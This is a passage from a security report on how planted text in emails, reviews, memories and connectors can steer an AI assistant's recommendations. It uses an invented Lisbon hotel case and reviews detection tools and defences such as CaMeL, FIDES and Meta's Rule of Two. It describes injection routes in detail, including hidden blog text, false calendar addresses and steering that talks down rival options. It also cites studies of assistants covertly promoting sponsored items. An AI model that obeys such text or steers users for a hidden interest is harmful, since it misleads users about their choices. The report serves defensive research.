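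The assistants often made that case by talking down the alternatives. They added caveats to books without a sponsor or described them in a few flat words. Both predicted the choice of a sponsored book more strongly than personal arguments did, but Salvi and colleagues did not vary either one experimentally, so they can't say that it caused the choice. A user who checked every claim about the Corvane could still miss this steering, because it would appear in what the assistant wrote about the other hotels.

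Labels and an advance warning lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, though the difference could be due to chance. Users of a hijacked assistant would have less protection, because neither the assistant nor its operator would detect that the recommendation needed a label.

Participants could also exchange their book for one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants created real conviction. But the conviction was modest, since most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive assistant. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were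 not necessarily worse. The study therefore measures influence over a choice but not resulting harm, such as the sleep lost by a user sent to the Corvane.

In this study, the assistant's operator ordered the promotion, and no outsider planted anything. The same is true of other work with real people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed purchases or personal conflicts with an AI agent. An agent given only a hidden aim could sway decisions as effectively as one also given established psychological tactics. If this holds for planted text, an attacker can state a goal and let the assistant choose the methods.

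*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) has real users ask an assistant for advice about careers, money, digital privacy, health and relationships, while the assistant either supports their wellbeing or serves a hidden interest of the system's owner. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites earlier research in which such assistants measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term. However, a change in belief doesn't always affect what a person decides.

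Separate studies show that outsiders can use planted text to make an assistant promote a product, and that many people accept what such an assistant suggests. Estimating the combined effect requires an assumption about how often the planted text works. In the book study, persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 points compared with placement alone. If planted text made the assistant equally persuasive in half of all conversations, the average gain would be about 17 points.

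That estimate may not apply to larger purchases. Participants were choosing a free ebook, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone about to spend £300 on two nights at the Corvane has more reason to check, and would see the road on a map.

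## How cross-domain paths are found and tested

To protect the hotel advice, a developer has to know which strangers' text can reach it and how often that text changes the answer. Finding out takes six steps:

1. List the sources and who can write to each.
2. List the recommendations the assistant gives and what a bad one would cost.
3. Draw the links that carry text or data from one place to another.
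4. Search for every route from a writable source to a recommendation.
5. Rank the routes.
6. Confirm the highest-ranked routes by experiment.

### Listing sources, recommendations and links

The connectors are the obvious sources. *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*, by the security vendor PromptArmor, adds uploaded files, which can bring in untrusted text, and memories and projects, which carry material into later sessions. Tool descriptions are also sources. So is the form that lists a tool's inputs for the model, because each field can hold free text that the model reads, as Shen and colleagues point out.

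The developer should check each field separately, since one service can mix text from several authors. On a booking site, the hotel writes the description and guests write the reviews. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent searching for weak points wrongly treated operations such as merging a code change or looking up a user's profile as trusted. Other users write the titles of code changes and the biographies in profiles.

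Connectors hide some sources. According to PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service to fulfil a request. That service's model may read a stranger's text first and pass on only a summary.

For each recommendation, the developer writes down what the user would lose by following bad advice. The risk ratings for Google's assistant barely accounted for such losses, so the developer can't use them for this step.

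Text and data can then move along four kinds of link:

- **Shared context**, within one conversation.
- **Memory**, from one conversation to another.
- **One tool's output as another's input.** The calendar supplies the meeting's address, and the assistant searches for hotels near it.
- **Summaries.** Suppose the assistant writes a digest of new email into the user's notes each morning. A planted paragraph can survive in the digest after the user has deleted the email.

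### The hotel example as a table

Suppose that, besides hotels, the user asks the same assistant about shares and remedies for poor sleep, each time in a new conversation. The assistant reads the notes for every request but opens the mailbox and calendar only for travel. It saves memories only from emails and web pages. For hotels, the market data connector returns a single figure, the exchange rate. The table lists the routes from each source to each kind of advice.

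| Source | Hotel (£300 at stake) | Shares (£5,000 at stake) | Sleep remedy (health at stake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Context, memory, digest | Memory, digest | Memory, digest |
| Calendar | Context, address | None | None |
| Web search | Context, memory | Context, memory | Context, memory |
| Notes | Context | Context | Context |
| Market data | Exchange rate | Context | None |
| Hotel booking | Context | None | None |

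There are 21 routes. Five stay within one domain: from the booking site to the hotel advice, from market data to the share advice, and, for each of the three requests, from the pages the assistant finds to the advice on that request. The other 16 cross domains, if email, calendar and notes count as domains of their own.

A developer can find these routes by hand in a small system. In a larger one, a program can do it with three rules, written here in Datalog, a language for logical deduction in which ":-" means "if":

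```
steerable(Advice) :- writable(Source), reaches(Source, Advice).
reaches(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
reaches(X, Z) :- link(X, Y), reaches(Y, Z).
```

The map must have a separate point for the context of each conversation. If the developer draws a single point called "context", every source will appear to reach every recommendation, which would be accurate only for a user who asks about everything in one long conversation.

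Deleting a link and running the search again shows what a change to the assistant would achieve.

| Link removed | Routes lost | Source and advice no longer connected |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate from the market data connector | 1 | Market data and hotel |
| Mailbox search during hotel requests | 1 | None |
| Morning digest | 3 | None |
| Saving to memory | 6 | None |
| Notes connector | 6 | Notes and all three kinds of advice |
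| Memory and digest together | 9 | Email and shares; email and sleep remedy |

Turning off memory removes six routes, but every source still has a route to the same advice as before. An attacker who writes to the mailbox can still influence the share advice unless the developer also removes the digest. Disconnecting the notes removes six routes, including the three that run through the digest, but the notes also record that the user wants a quiet room. Without them, the assistant might recommend the Hotel Corvane even with no attacker involved.

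### Deciding which routes to test first

A rough score for a route is the chance that the planted text reaches the assistant, multiplied by the chance that it then changes the advice and by the loss if it does. Suppose the assistant opens the attacker's email in 60% of hotel requests and follows it half the time. With £300 at stake, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 × £300 = £90. A planted web page might have only a 5% chance of leaving a false memory about shares. If that memory also changed the advice half the time, with £5,000 at stake, the score would be 0.05 × 0.5 × £5,000 = £125. The web page therefore deserves testing first, even though it is less likely to succeed. All these probabilities are guesses until someone measures them.

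Zhang, Hu and colleagues give each flow of data four labels to estimate whether text will arrive. The labels record whether the tool passes the text on word for word, how easily an outsider can write it, whether the output can express an instruction, and whether anything filters it. A public web page returned in full scores as dangerous on all four. A tool that returns only an identifier or a yes-or-no value scores low because its output cannot hold an instruction.

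The label about expressing an instruction can mislead when applied to recommendations. The exchange rate would score low because it is a single number, but a false rate can still change which hotel is chosen. A developer who borrows these labels should therefore add one for whether the assistant calculates or compares anything with the output.

### ATAG and the trip planner

Attack graphs automate the search for routes. They come from network security, where analysts use them to trace how an intruder could move from one machine to the next. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adapts MulVAL, an existing open-source program, to applications built from several AI agents. The analyst enters facts, such as which agent receives the user's request, which agents pass output or memory to each other, which can reach the internet and which model each uses. MulVAL applies rules to these facts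 and draws a logical attack graph that shows each step with the conditions it depends on.

One of the two test applications is a trip planner with three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The first agent extracts the destination and dates, the second researches the city, and the third writes the itinerary. The attack adds a sentence to the user's request instructing the planner to prefer a particular blog. The research agent opens the blog, which contains hidden text praising a venue at a location the attacker chose, and the third agent includes that venue in the itinerary.

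ATAG represents this with three linked rules:

- The agent that takes the request is open to prompt injection if its model has a known weakness and nothing filters the input.
- The research agent can then overstep its task if its model has a matching weakness and it can reach the internet.
- The itinerary agent can then give the user misinformation if its model is vulnerable to crafted web content.

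A rule applies only when all its conditions hold. If the analyst records an input filter at the first agent, the whole route therefore disappears from the graph, even though a real filter would miss some attacks.

ATAG can therefore represent a steered recommendation, which few of these tools can do. In the trip planner, both the planted text and the advice concern travel, but an analyst could model a cross-domain path by adding facts for a mailbox or a memory. The published rules for this attack start at the agent that receives the user's request, so the analyst would also have to add a rule to cover a hostile page that the research agent finds on its own. The "misinformation" end point doesn't distinguish a dangerous venue from a mediocre one, and the graph contains no clean itinerary for comparison.

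ATAG ranks routes by multiplying scores along the path. Its likelihoods come from attack success rates in a database the researchers built from three papers and their own attacks. The database had 44 records covering 37 model versions. A rate measured for one attack on one model may be a poor guide to another. ATAG also estimates the impact of an attack on each agent from the agent's number of connections. By this measure, an attack on the agent that writes the itinerary has no more impact than one on the agent that extracts the dates, and less than one on the agent that does the research.

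Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. They had written the rules for those attacks, so the result confirms that the notation can describe such attacks but is weak evidence that ATAG would find a route nobody had thought of. In the other test application, an automated email responder, the attack ends in data theft, which is a forbidden action and not a recommendation.

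### Judging a tool from its description

Drawing links between tools requires knowing what each one returns, but developers often can't inspect someone else's server. Zhang, Hu and colleagues examined 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 3,007 (16%) offered a remote connection with no public code or package. Testing a live service may require planting hostile text where other people's assistants will read it.

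The program MCPSEC reads only the name, description and input form that each tool supplies when it registers. A language model, GPT-5.4 in the main test, guesses which outside sources the tool must draw on and how the data reaches the assistant. Ordinary code assembles those guesses into possible flows and discards malformed ones. The language model then applies the four labels and writes an attack scenario for each flow it classifies as vulnerable. The analysis costs about $1.65 per server.

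The researchers tested MCPSEC on 177 tools from 20 popular open-source servers without giving it the code. In separate controlled tests, they confirmed that 95 of the tools were vulnerable. MCPSEC found 94 of the 95 (98.9%), and an AI agent that could revise its own answers found 81 (85.3%).

The 98.9% is recall, the share of confirmed problems that the program caught. A program that flagged every tool would score 100%. MCPSEC flagged 143 of the 177 tools and the agent flagged 98, so MCPSEC flagged 45 more tools and caught 13 more confirmed problems. The 82 tools without a confirmed problem aren't known to be safe, because the researchers couldn't test some of them safely and couldn't rule out a weakness in others, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from these results.

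Checks on the 143 flagged tools give some idea of the accuracy. After reading the source code, the evaluators judged 35 of the attack scenarios (24.5%) implausible, usually because the tool reduced outside content to something like a count or status code, which incidentally removed the planted text. When the evaluators ran the tools, 104 (72.7%) returned outside content in a form that could carry an instruction. Only six had an effective filter.

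MCPSEC counts a tool as vulnerable if an outsider's text can reach the model's context intact enough to work as an instruction, whether or not a model obeys it. It therefore helps identify the first links of a route but doesn't show whether the route leads to a recommendation or a forbidden action. It examines one tool at a time and leaves out memory, chains of tools and malicious servers. Li and colleagues' scanner, Chord, covers part of that gap by inserting hostile helper tools, but it doesn't test whether they affect the assistant's recommendations either.

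A developer can trace the data directly when the code is public. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) introduces a program that follows data into MCP servers and back out to the model. Across 15,452 code repositories, the program flagged 549 groups of suspected flows, and manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Unlike a tool's description, its code shows whether the tool alters or discards outside text before returning it.

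### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, analyzes tools in combination, noting that an assistant may use any subset of its tools in one task. A set of n tools has 2ⁿ subsets, so the six connectors in the hotel example have 64 and 20 tools have about a million. Invariant's toxic flow analysis builds a graph of possible tool sequences and labels the tools by properties such as how far their content can be trusted and how sensitive their data is. It then scores the sequences that could end in a security violation.

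Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two such flows. A data leak flow needs a tool that reads untrusted content, one that reads private data and one that can send information out. A destructive flow needs an untrusted source and a tool that can do irreversible harm, such as deleting a file or sending money.

The Corvane attack fits neither definition. The email is untrusted and the notes are private, but nothing leaves the assistant except an answer to the user. If the booking connector can pay for a room, the scanner might report a destructive flow from the mailbox to the payment. That warning would concern unauthorised spending, but the user in the example authorises the payment.

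A simple definition of steered advice, an untrusted source plus a request for a recommendation, would flag nearly every assistant that searches the web, so a developer would still have to rank and test the results. Invariant Labs gives no accuracy figures for its method. Snyk now includes toxic flow checks in its *Agent Scan*, which also looks for prompt injection and poisoned tool descriptions.

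### Measuring the effect of a route

A map can show that an email could reach the hotel advice. To learn whether it changes the advice, the developer runs the same request with and without the planted content and calculates

effect = p(planted) − p(clean)

where each p is the share of runs in which the assistant recommends the target. The rule for what counts as a recommendation has to be in place before the runs begin. In the following invented case, only the assistant's first choice counts.

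The developer asks the assistant for a Lisbon hotel 100 times. The assistant puts the Corvane first in 9 of 50 clean runs (18%) and 31 of 50 manipulated runs (62%), so the manipulation raises the rate by 44 percentage points. Reporting only the 62% would overstate the effect, because the assistant sometimes puts the Corvane first without manipulation.

Another 100 runs would give a slightly different answer. The standard error of the difference is

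√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 50) = 0.088

and 1.96 times this is 0.17. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 27 to 61 points. The attack clearly works in this setting, but its strength remains uncertain. To halve the width of the interval, the developer would need four times as many runs.

That calculation treats the 100 runs as independent repeats of one request, so it doesn't cover other cities or other users. A broader test would use 50 different requests and run each one with and without the manipulation. Suppose the assistant chose the target only in the manipulated run for 24 requests, only in the clean run for 2, in both for 7 and in neither for 17. The target is again chosen in 31 manipulated runs and 9 clean runs, and the effect is (24 − 2) / 50 = 44 points. The correct interval for matched pairs is slightly narrower, at about 28 to 60 points, and it gives some evidence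 about other requests of that kind.

Recording what the assistant opened helps locate the effect. Suppose it opened the planted email in 40 of the 50 manipulated runs and chose the Corvane in 29 of those 40, but chose it in only two of the other ten, close to the clean rate. The developer would then have good reason to expect that blocking access to the mailbox during hotel requests would remove most of the effect along this route. The routes through memory and the digest would need separate tests.

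Testing many routes creates false alarms. If none of the 16 cross-domain routes worked and the developer tested each one separately at the 95% confidence level, at least one would still appear to have an effect about 56% of the time. Repeating the promising tests with fresh runs guards against this. Tests can also miss routes that work. An attacker might get no recommendations in 50 runs even if the true rate were 6%, which could still be profitable for someone who sends the same email to thousands of people.

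### What the comparison has to control for

**Harmless text of equal length.** The ordinary email in the clean runs should match the planted one in length and relevance to the meeting, so that a longer context or an extra search result can't explain the difference. It would also be useful to add runs with an email that mentions the Corvane neutrally, because a mere mention could raise how often the assistant recommends it. The difference in recommendation rate between these runs and those with the planted paragraph measures what the attacker's wording adds.

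**Shuffled order.** If the booking site always lists the Corvane first, the assistant may favour it because of its position. The developer should shuffle both the hotel listings and the email search results, using the same order for the clean and manipulated runs in each pair. Keeping the natural order in some runs also makes sense, since a real attacker might benefit from an early position, as in Rashidi's tests.

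**Suitability for the user.** The target's recommendation rate shows whether the attacker succeeded, but not whether the user was worse off. Suppose the assistant recommended a quiet hotel within the price limit in 38 of the 50 clean runs, but in only 17 of the 50 manipulated runs. The rate of suitable recommendations then fell by 42 percentage points, almost as much as the 44 points the Corvane gained. If the target had been a quiet hotel, the attacker could have made the same gain with little harm to the user's sleep. The noise data used to judge suitability should come from a source the assistant can't read. For ranked lists, suitability can be measured with the suitability-aware score used in the investment experiments.

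The developer should also record whether the effect is an increase or a decrease, along with the recommendation rates of rival hotels. A test that looks only for increases would miss the suppression that Paeng found, and would miss anyone using suppression to harm a competitor.

These tests require the tester's own accounts and a private copy of the booking site, so that no stranger's assistant reads the planted text. The private copy may rank hotels differently from the real site, so the measured effect may also differ from the effect on the real site.

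### Why the map goes out of date

Connectors change after a developer has examined them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* found that 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed their "capabilities, permissions, and more" from mid-May to the end of June 2026. In July, Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, reported on the Russian news site SecurityLab that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks. The study's figure, however, covers much more than permission changes.

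| What changed | Count |
|---|---|
| New tools in existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to write | 21 |

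The connectors requested 86 new scopes in all, so at most 86 connectors, or about 3%, can have requested wider access in that formal sense. Some changes were large, such as Slack's connector going from 1 scope to 34 and Dropbox's from 8 tools to 24.

The 37% may be low for connectors that were listed for the whole period. The two directories together listed 1,442 connectors in early May and 2,468 at the end of June, so the 2,517 probably include many that were added late and had less time to change. Most of the changes could be ordinary product updates, and PromptArmor has an interest in making them look alarming because it sells monitoring for them.

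For recommendations, the 283 connectors that began adding instructions may matter more than the new permissions. ChatGPT had introduced a field that lets a connector place text directly in the model's context, and in early May no connector used it. PromptArmor says most use it to help the assistant work with their service, but the text can also affect how the assistant handles other tasks. On the hotel map, each of these connectors is a source with possible routes to the hotel, the shares and the sleep remedy, even if the user never uses it.

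A developer can store a copy of every tool description and look for differences. Invariant Labs' scanner warns when a description changes. But *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which compared 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers, notes that the official registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so the registry doesn't show changes in what a tool does.

A tool's behavior can change even when its description does not. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a database tool in which one version altered the database in read-only mode and a later version refused the same request. Comparing descriptions cannot catch such changes. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent identical requests to 16 servers over 77 days. The responses of seven tools drifted, although no server's reported version number changed. Such drift need not be hostile, but it can make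 an old test result wrong.

Constantly checking every connector takes a lot of work, and the sources disagree about where to look first. PromptArmor suggests using a connector's past changes to predict future ones. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, finds that this approach misses too many descriptions that need another review. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text that was reviewed and regularly rechecking all descriptions. This is safer for recommendations, because an attacker who plans to exploit a trusted tool has good reason to leave its description unchanged until the attack.

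The developer needs to redraw the links when a new tool or instruction field is added, and repeat the experiment when a description, the model or a default changes. For example, the booking connector could start sorting hotels by the commission they pay instead of by price, without any change to its description or the map. The developer would notice only by asking for the Lisbon hotel again and comparing the new clean runs with the old ones.

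## Defences that separate sources and track where text came from

A map of routes tells a developer which links to cut. The simplest cut is to leave a connector closed.

### Opening only the connectors a task needs

The assistant could handle the Lisbon request without the mailbox or the web, because the calendar, the notes and the booking site have the essential information. If the assistant can't access the mailbox, the attacker's email can't affect the hotel advice in that conversation, however persuasive the email is.

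The assistant has to decide what it can access before it reads text from strangers, because planted text could otherwise lead it to grant itself more access. One way to do this is a tool filter, which has the model select at the start the tools a request needs and removes the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a tool filter in AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an assistant with no defence and 20 against one with the filter.

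A filter of this kind works well against unauthorised actions, since an instruction to send money fails if the assistant has no payment tool. But an attacker can steer a recommendation using only a source the assistant reads, so protecting advice means closing connectors that the assistant reads from, and these are harder to give up. For example, if the assistant can't open a mailbox containing the airline's confirmation of a flight home on the second evening, it may recommend a two-night stay when the user needs only one night.

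Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*. A user asks the assistant to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email, and Bob's email links to a shared document with the booking details. If the system set the assistant's permissions in advance, based only on the user's request, the assistant can't open the document.

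A developer could instead let the assistant read email from certain senders only. A search limited to the airline's messages would find the flight times and miss the attacker's email. Mail servers can check that a message comes from the address it shows, but someone still has to know which senders to allow. These measures don't stop a planted hotel review, because the assistant has to use the booking site to find a room.

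### A separate model to read the mail

The programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that developers split the work between two models. A planner talks to the user and chooses the tools. A reader processes outside text but has no tools of its own. In the hotel example, the split works like this:

1. The planner asks for a mailbox search.
2. The software stores the emails as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
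3. The planner asks the reader for the flight times in that variable.
4. The software stores the reader's answer in a second variable and passes it to the hotel search.

The planner never sees the attacker's paragraph. How much of the paragraph's influence gets through depends on what the planner asks for.

| Request to the reader | What a planted paragraph can still do |
|---|---|
| Is there a flight confirmation? (yes or no) | Cause a wrong answer |
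| Arrival and departure dates | Move the stay to nights when only the Corvane has rooms |
| Which of these eight hotels do the organisers suggest? | Name the Corvane |
| Summarise anything relevant to the trip | Carry the whole promotion into the answer |

Costa and colleagues rank the reader's answers by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no value holds one bit, a choice from a fixed list holds somewhat more, and free text has no limit. A policy can then let the planner act on a yes or no from an untrusted email but not on free text from the same email.

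This ranking works better for attacks on actions than for attacks on advice. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight hotels carries at most three. Three bits are too few to encode an order to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, but enough to name the Corvane. To protect the recommendation, the developer has to prevent the planner from taking the choice of hotel from the mailbox, even in a tightly restricted format.

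In one of Costa and colleagues' worked examples, a user asks the assistant to check the ratings of a Paris hotel and book it if it scores above 4. The reader processes the ratings and reviews, the planner sees only the word "true", and the assistant makes the reservation. A planted review that led the reader to answer "true" wrongly would be enough to make the assistant book the hotel, even though the planner never saw the review. Costa and colleagues accept that outside text can manipulate the reader, and give the example of an email that makes it return an empty summary.

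### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), adds a fixed plan to the separate reader. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the planner sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calls the tools and sends outside text to the reader. The plan already exists when the assistant opens its first email, so nothing in the email can add a step.

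For the Lisbon trip, the program might do the following:

1. Take the meeting's dates and address from the calendar.
2. Find the flight confirmation in the mailbox and have the reader extract the times.
3. Search the booking site for rooms near the address at £160 or less.
4. Have the reader pick the quietest room from the listings and reviews.
5. Show the user the result.

The attacker's email can reach the reader only at step 2, where it can at most falsify the flight times, so its promotion of the Corvane would not affect the hotel choice. This conclusion comes from the design, not an experiment, and it depends on how the planner words step 2. A request for "anything useful about the trip" would let the promotion through. A planted review could influence the choice more easily, because the reader chooses the hotel from the reviews at step 4.

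A fixed plan doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the plan is to find Bob's address in a set of messages and write to him, a planted message can supply a different address. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

Assistants complete fewer tasks with these defences. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, reduce task completion in AgentDojo by up to 30%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the company SentinelAI, gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%, but its reference for that figure leads to a different paper. Part of the loss comes from the fixed plan,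 which can't change in response to what the tools return.

CaMeLoT, the 2026 extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, which lists the states the program can be in and the possible steps between them. A standard checking program then tests rules against every path. One rule reads:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

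AG means "in every state on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If a plan breaks a rule, the planner receives the path that broke it and tries again. The check can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops.

The sample rules cover matters such as payments, messages and computer access. A developer who modelled the final answer as a step could also write a rule about advice, such as requiring the assistant to consult an independent noise map before it recommends a hotel. The check would confirm that the plan includes the map, but not that the reader gives it any weight.

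### FIDES labels the data

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, lets the planner respond to what it finds. It labels each piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest trust level among them:

T + T → T

T + U → U

U + U → U

FIDES hides untrusted results, such as emails, in variables because adding them directly to the conversation would make the whole conversation untrusted. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without opening it, ask the reader about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. A separate rule stops the assistant from sending data to people who aren't allowed to read it.

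With these policies in force, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded by Costa and colleagues' count, compared with 21 when they switched the policies off. The cost appears in the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed. These figures give equal weight to AgentDojo's four environments:

| Assistant | With GPT-4o | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| No enforced policies, no hidden variables | 84% | 84% |
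| Labels and policies, no hidden variables | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with policies | 50% | 61% |

The paper's headline gains of 8% and 16% compare FIDES with the middle row. Compared with the undefended assistant, FIDES completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks with GPT-4o and 23 fewer with o1. Both models are now old, and the smaller loss with o1 suggests that newer models would lose less. However, the policy causes some of the failures by design. For example, many banking tasks tell the assistant to follow instructions in a file, and the policy then blocks the payment.

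Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison unfair to defences like FIDES. In practice, people have to approve many of an undefended assistant's actions, while a labelled one needs approval only when an action breaks the policy. They therefore measure how many tasks an assistant completes with at most k approvals. Their design, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were allowed, and cut total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

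PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But an endorsement covers everything in the data. A user who endorses the email about the Lisbon meeting for its practical details also endorses the paragraph about the Corvane, which the software then treats as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues measured approvals in runs without attacks, so their figures don't show how often users would endorse planted text.

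### Why one scale of trust is not enough

Hotel advice shows the limits of the lowest-trust rule. Suppose the user wrote the notes and the calendar entry, so both are trusted.

| Inputs to the answer | Label of the answer |
|---|---|
| Notes and calendar | Trusted |
| Notes, calendar and honest hotel reviews | Untrusted |
| Notes, calendar, honest hotel reviews and the attacker's email | Untrusted |

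The notes and calendar don't name any hotels, so any useful answer is labelled untrusted before the attacker does anything. Adding the planted email doesn't change that label. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of this kind of labelling, labels guarantee that changing untrusted data can't change a value that tests as trusted. This strong guarantee doesn't cover advice based on reviews, because such advice never tests as trusted.

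More levels wouldn't solve the problem. CaMeLoT has four, ranging from values written into the plan to the reader's output, and it would put the email and the reviews on the same one. A developer could rank them separately, but the airline's email is the better source for flight times and a guest's review is the better source for noise, so no single order is right for both questions.

### Limiting each source to certain decisions

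The alternative is to specify what each source may be used for. Costa and colleagues describe a label that could support this. It lists everyone who could have written the data, instead of giving a trust level, and combined data takes the union of the lists. An answer based on the notes and reviews would have the label {user, hotels, guests}. If the email also contributed, the label would include anyone who has the user's email address, so the two answers would no longer have the same label.

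A simple rule could then require the writers of an answer to be a subset of those allowed for that decision. For hotels, the allowed set might be {user, hotels, guests}. But the flight times come from the mailbox, so this rule would reject good advice along with bad. The limits have to apply to parts of the decision:

| Source | What it may supply for the hotel decision |
|---|---|
| Email | Flight times |
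| Calendar | Meeting dates and address |
| Notes | Price limit, need for quiet |
| Market data | Exchange rate |
| Hotel booking | Available rooms, prices, reviews |
| Web search | Street noise, transport |

FIDES can already apply different rules to different parts of one tool call. For instance, it can allow untrusted text in a message but require the recipient to come from a trusted source. A developer could make hotel ranking a tool call with separate inputs for dates, price and noise, each with its own permitted sources. The model that writes the final answer would then receive the ranked list and the reasons for it, but not the emails.

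Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with the two-level trust scale, not with lists of writers, so their results don't show how well limits based on such lists would work or how many ordinary requests they would disrupt. Dabas and colleagues tested a related filter on stored memories, but it sorts entries by subject rather than by who wrote them.

Such limits would help most against cross-domain attacks, but even there an attacker would still have some influence. An attacker could send a calendar invitation with a false meeting address next door to the Corvane, and the assistant would search for hotels there. The limits would not protect against the Corvane's false claim of a quiet courtyard, because the booking site is an approved source of information about rooms.

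### Attacks that change only the answer

CaMeL and FIDES apply their policies when the assistant is about to call a tool, so they don't check replies that only give advice.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the test environment behind many of these results, contains an attack of this type. It simulates office work, Slack, travel and banking, and its first version has 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal. Most of the goals require an action, such as reserving the most expensive hotel in Paris, but in one travel attack the assistant only has to say that the user should absolutely visit a particular hotel because it is gorgeous.

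Fixed programs decide whether an attack succeeded, rather than a model's judgment. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), they inspect the simulated environment afterwards, for example to check whether an email was sent. Praising a hotel doesn't change that environment, so the program has to examine the assistant's reply. It can search for a name or phrase, but it can't tell whether the assistant compared the hotels fairly.

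Costa and colleagues state that FIDES does not protect against the hotel attack, because the attack neither changes the planner's course nor leaks private data. They exclude it from their count of real successes. In the travel setting, AgentDojo counted 11 successful attacks against the assistant with labels and policies but no hidden variables, and 14 against a stricter version that hid all untrusted text from the planner. Costa and colleagues' exclusions reduce both figures to zero. They also exclude an attack that adds a harmless calendar entry, and the paper doesn't give a separate figure for the hotel attack.

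The stricter version can fail because it hides text from the planner but not from the user. The planner can put a variable's name in its reply, and the software then replaces the name with the review, including the promotion. With its policies on, FIDES itself allowed no successful attacks in the travel tests, even by AgentDojo's scoring. This is encouraging, but the result covers only one attack wording and one model, and the designers say FIDES doesn't cover this threat.

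Their first remedy is to build answers from trusted text alone, which they expect would make the system much less useful. Their classification of tasks supports this, since a model has to process retrieved data in every travel task. Their second is to show the user the "untrusted" label or block the text. But an honest answer based on reviews would have the same label, so users would see the warning on nearly every hotel recommendation and probably learn to ignore it. In the book study by Salvi and colleagues, even labels that singled out the promoted items, together with a warning, had only a small and uncertain effect.

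FIDES could enforce a rule on replies if someone wrote a suitable one. Its formal model treats the final reply as an action with a label, and Costa and colleagues note that the software can check policies after every action by the planner, but they chose to treat replies as inconsequential. FIDES still lacks a rule that distinguishes sound hotel advice from steered advice, and a two-level label can't make that distinction.

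CaMeL has the same gap at the output. Tallam and Miller point out that it controls what goes into tools but doesn't inspect the assistant's final reply to the user. In their example, the assistant summarises a document and repeats a line from it telling someone to forward a file. They suggest scanning replies for suspicious links, attempts to override instructions and contradictions with the task, but a polite paragraph in favour of the Corvane would contain none of these.

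Newer work often uses the same checkpoint. *StepGuard* (2026) places its guard model just before the assistant runs a tool. It also uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which includes shopping tasks and helpful instructions from third parties. Including helpful instructions makes the test more realistic, because an assistant that ignored every third-party instruction, such as a hotel's directions for late check-in, would be less useful.

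AgentDojo combines each attacker's goal only with user tasks from the same setting, so it tests its hotel attack only on travel tasks. The scores for CaMeL and FIDES therefore don't measure whether an email can change a hotel recommendation in another setting.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a guideline for developers who can't yet rely on a model to recognise planted instructions. It lists three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An assistant may have any two of these within one session. If a task needs all three, it has to be supervised by a person or through another reliable check.

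Whether the rule protects hotel advice depends on which property the developer gives up.

| Property given up | Planted email about the Corvane | Planted review of the Corvane |
|---|---|---|
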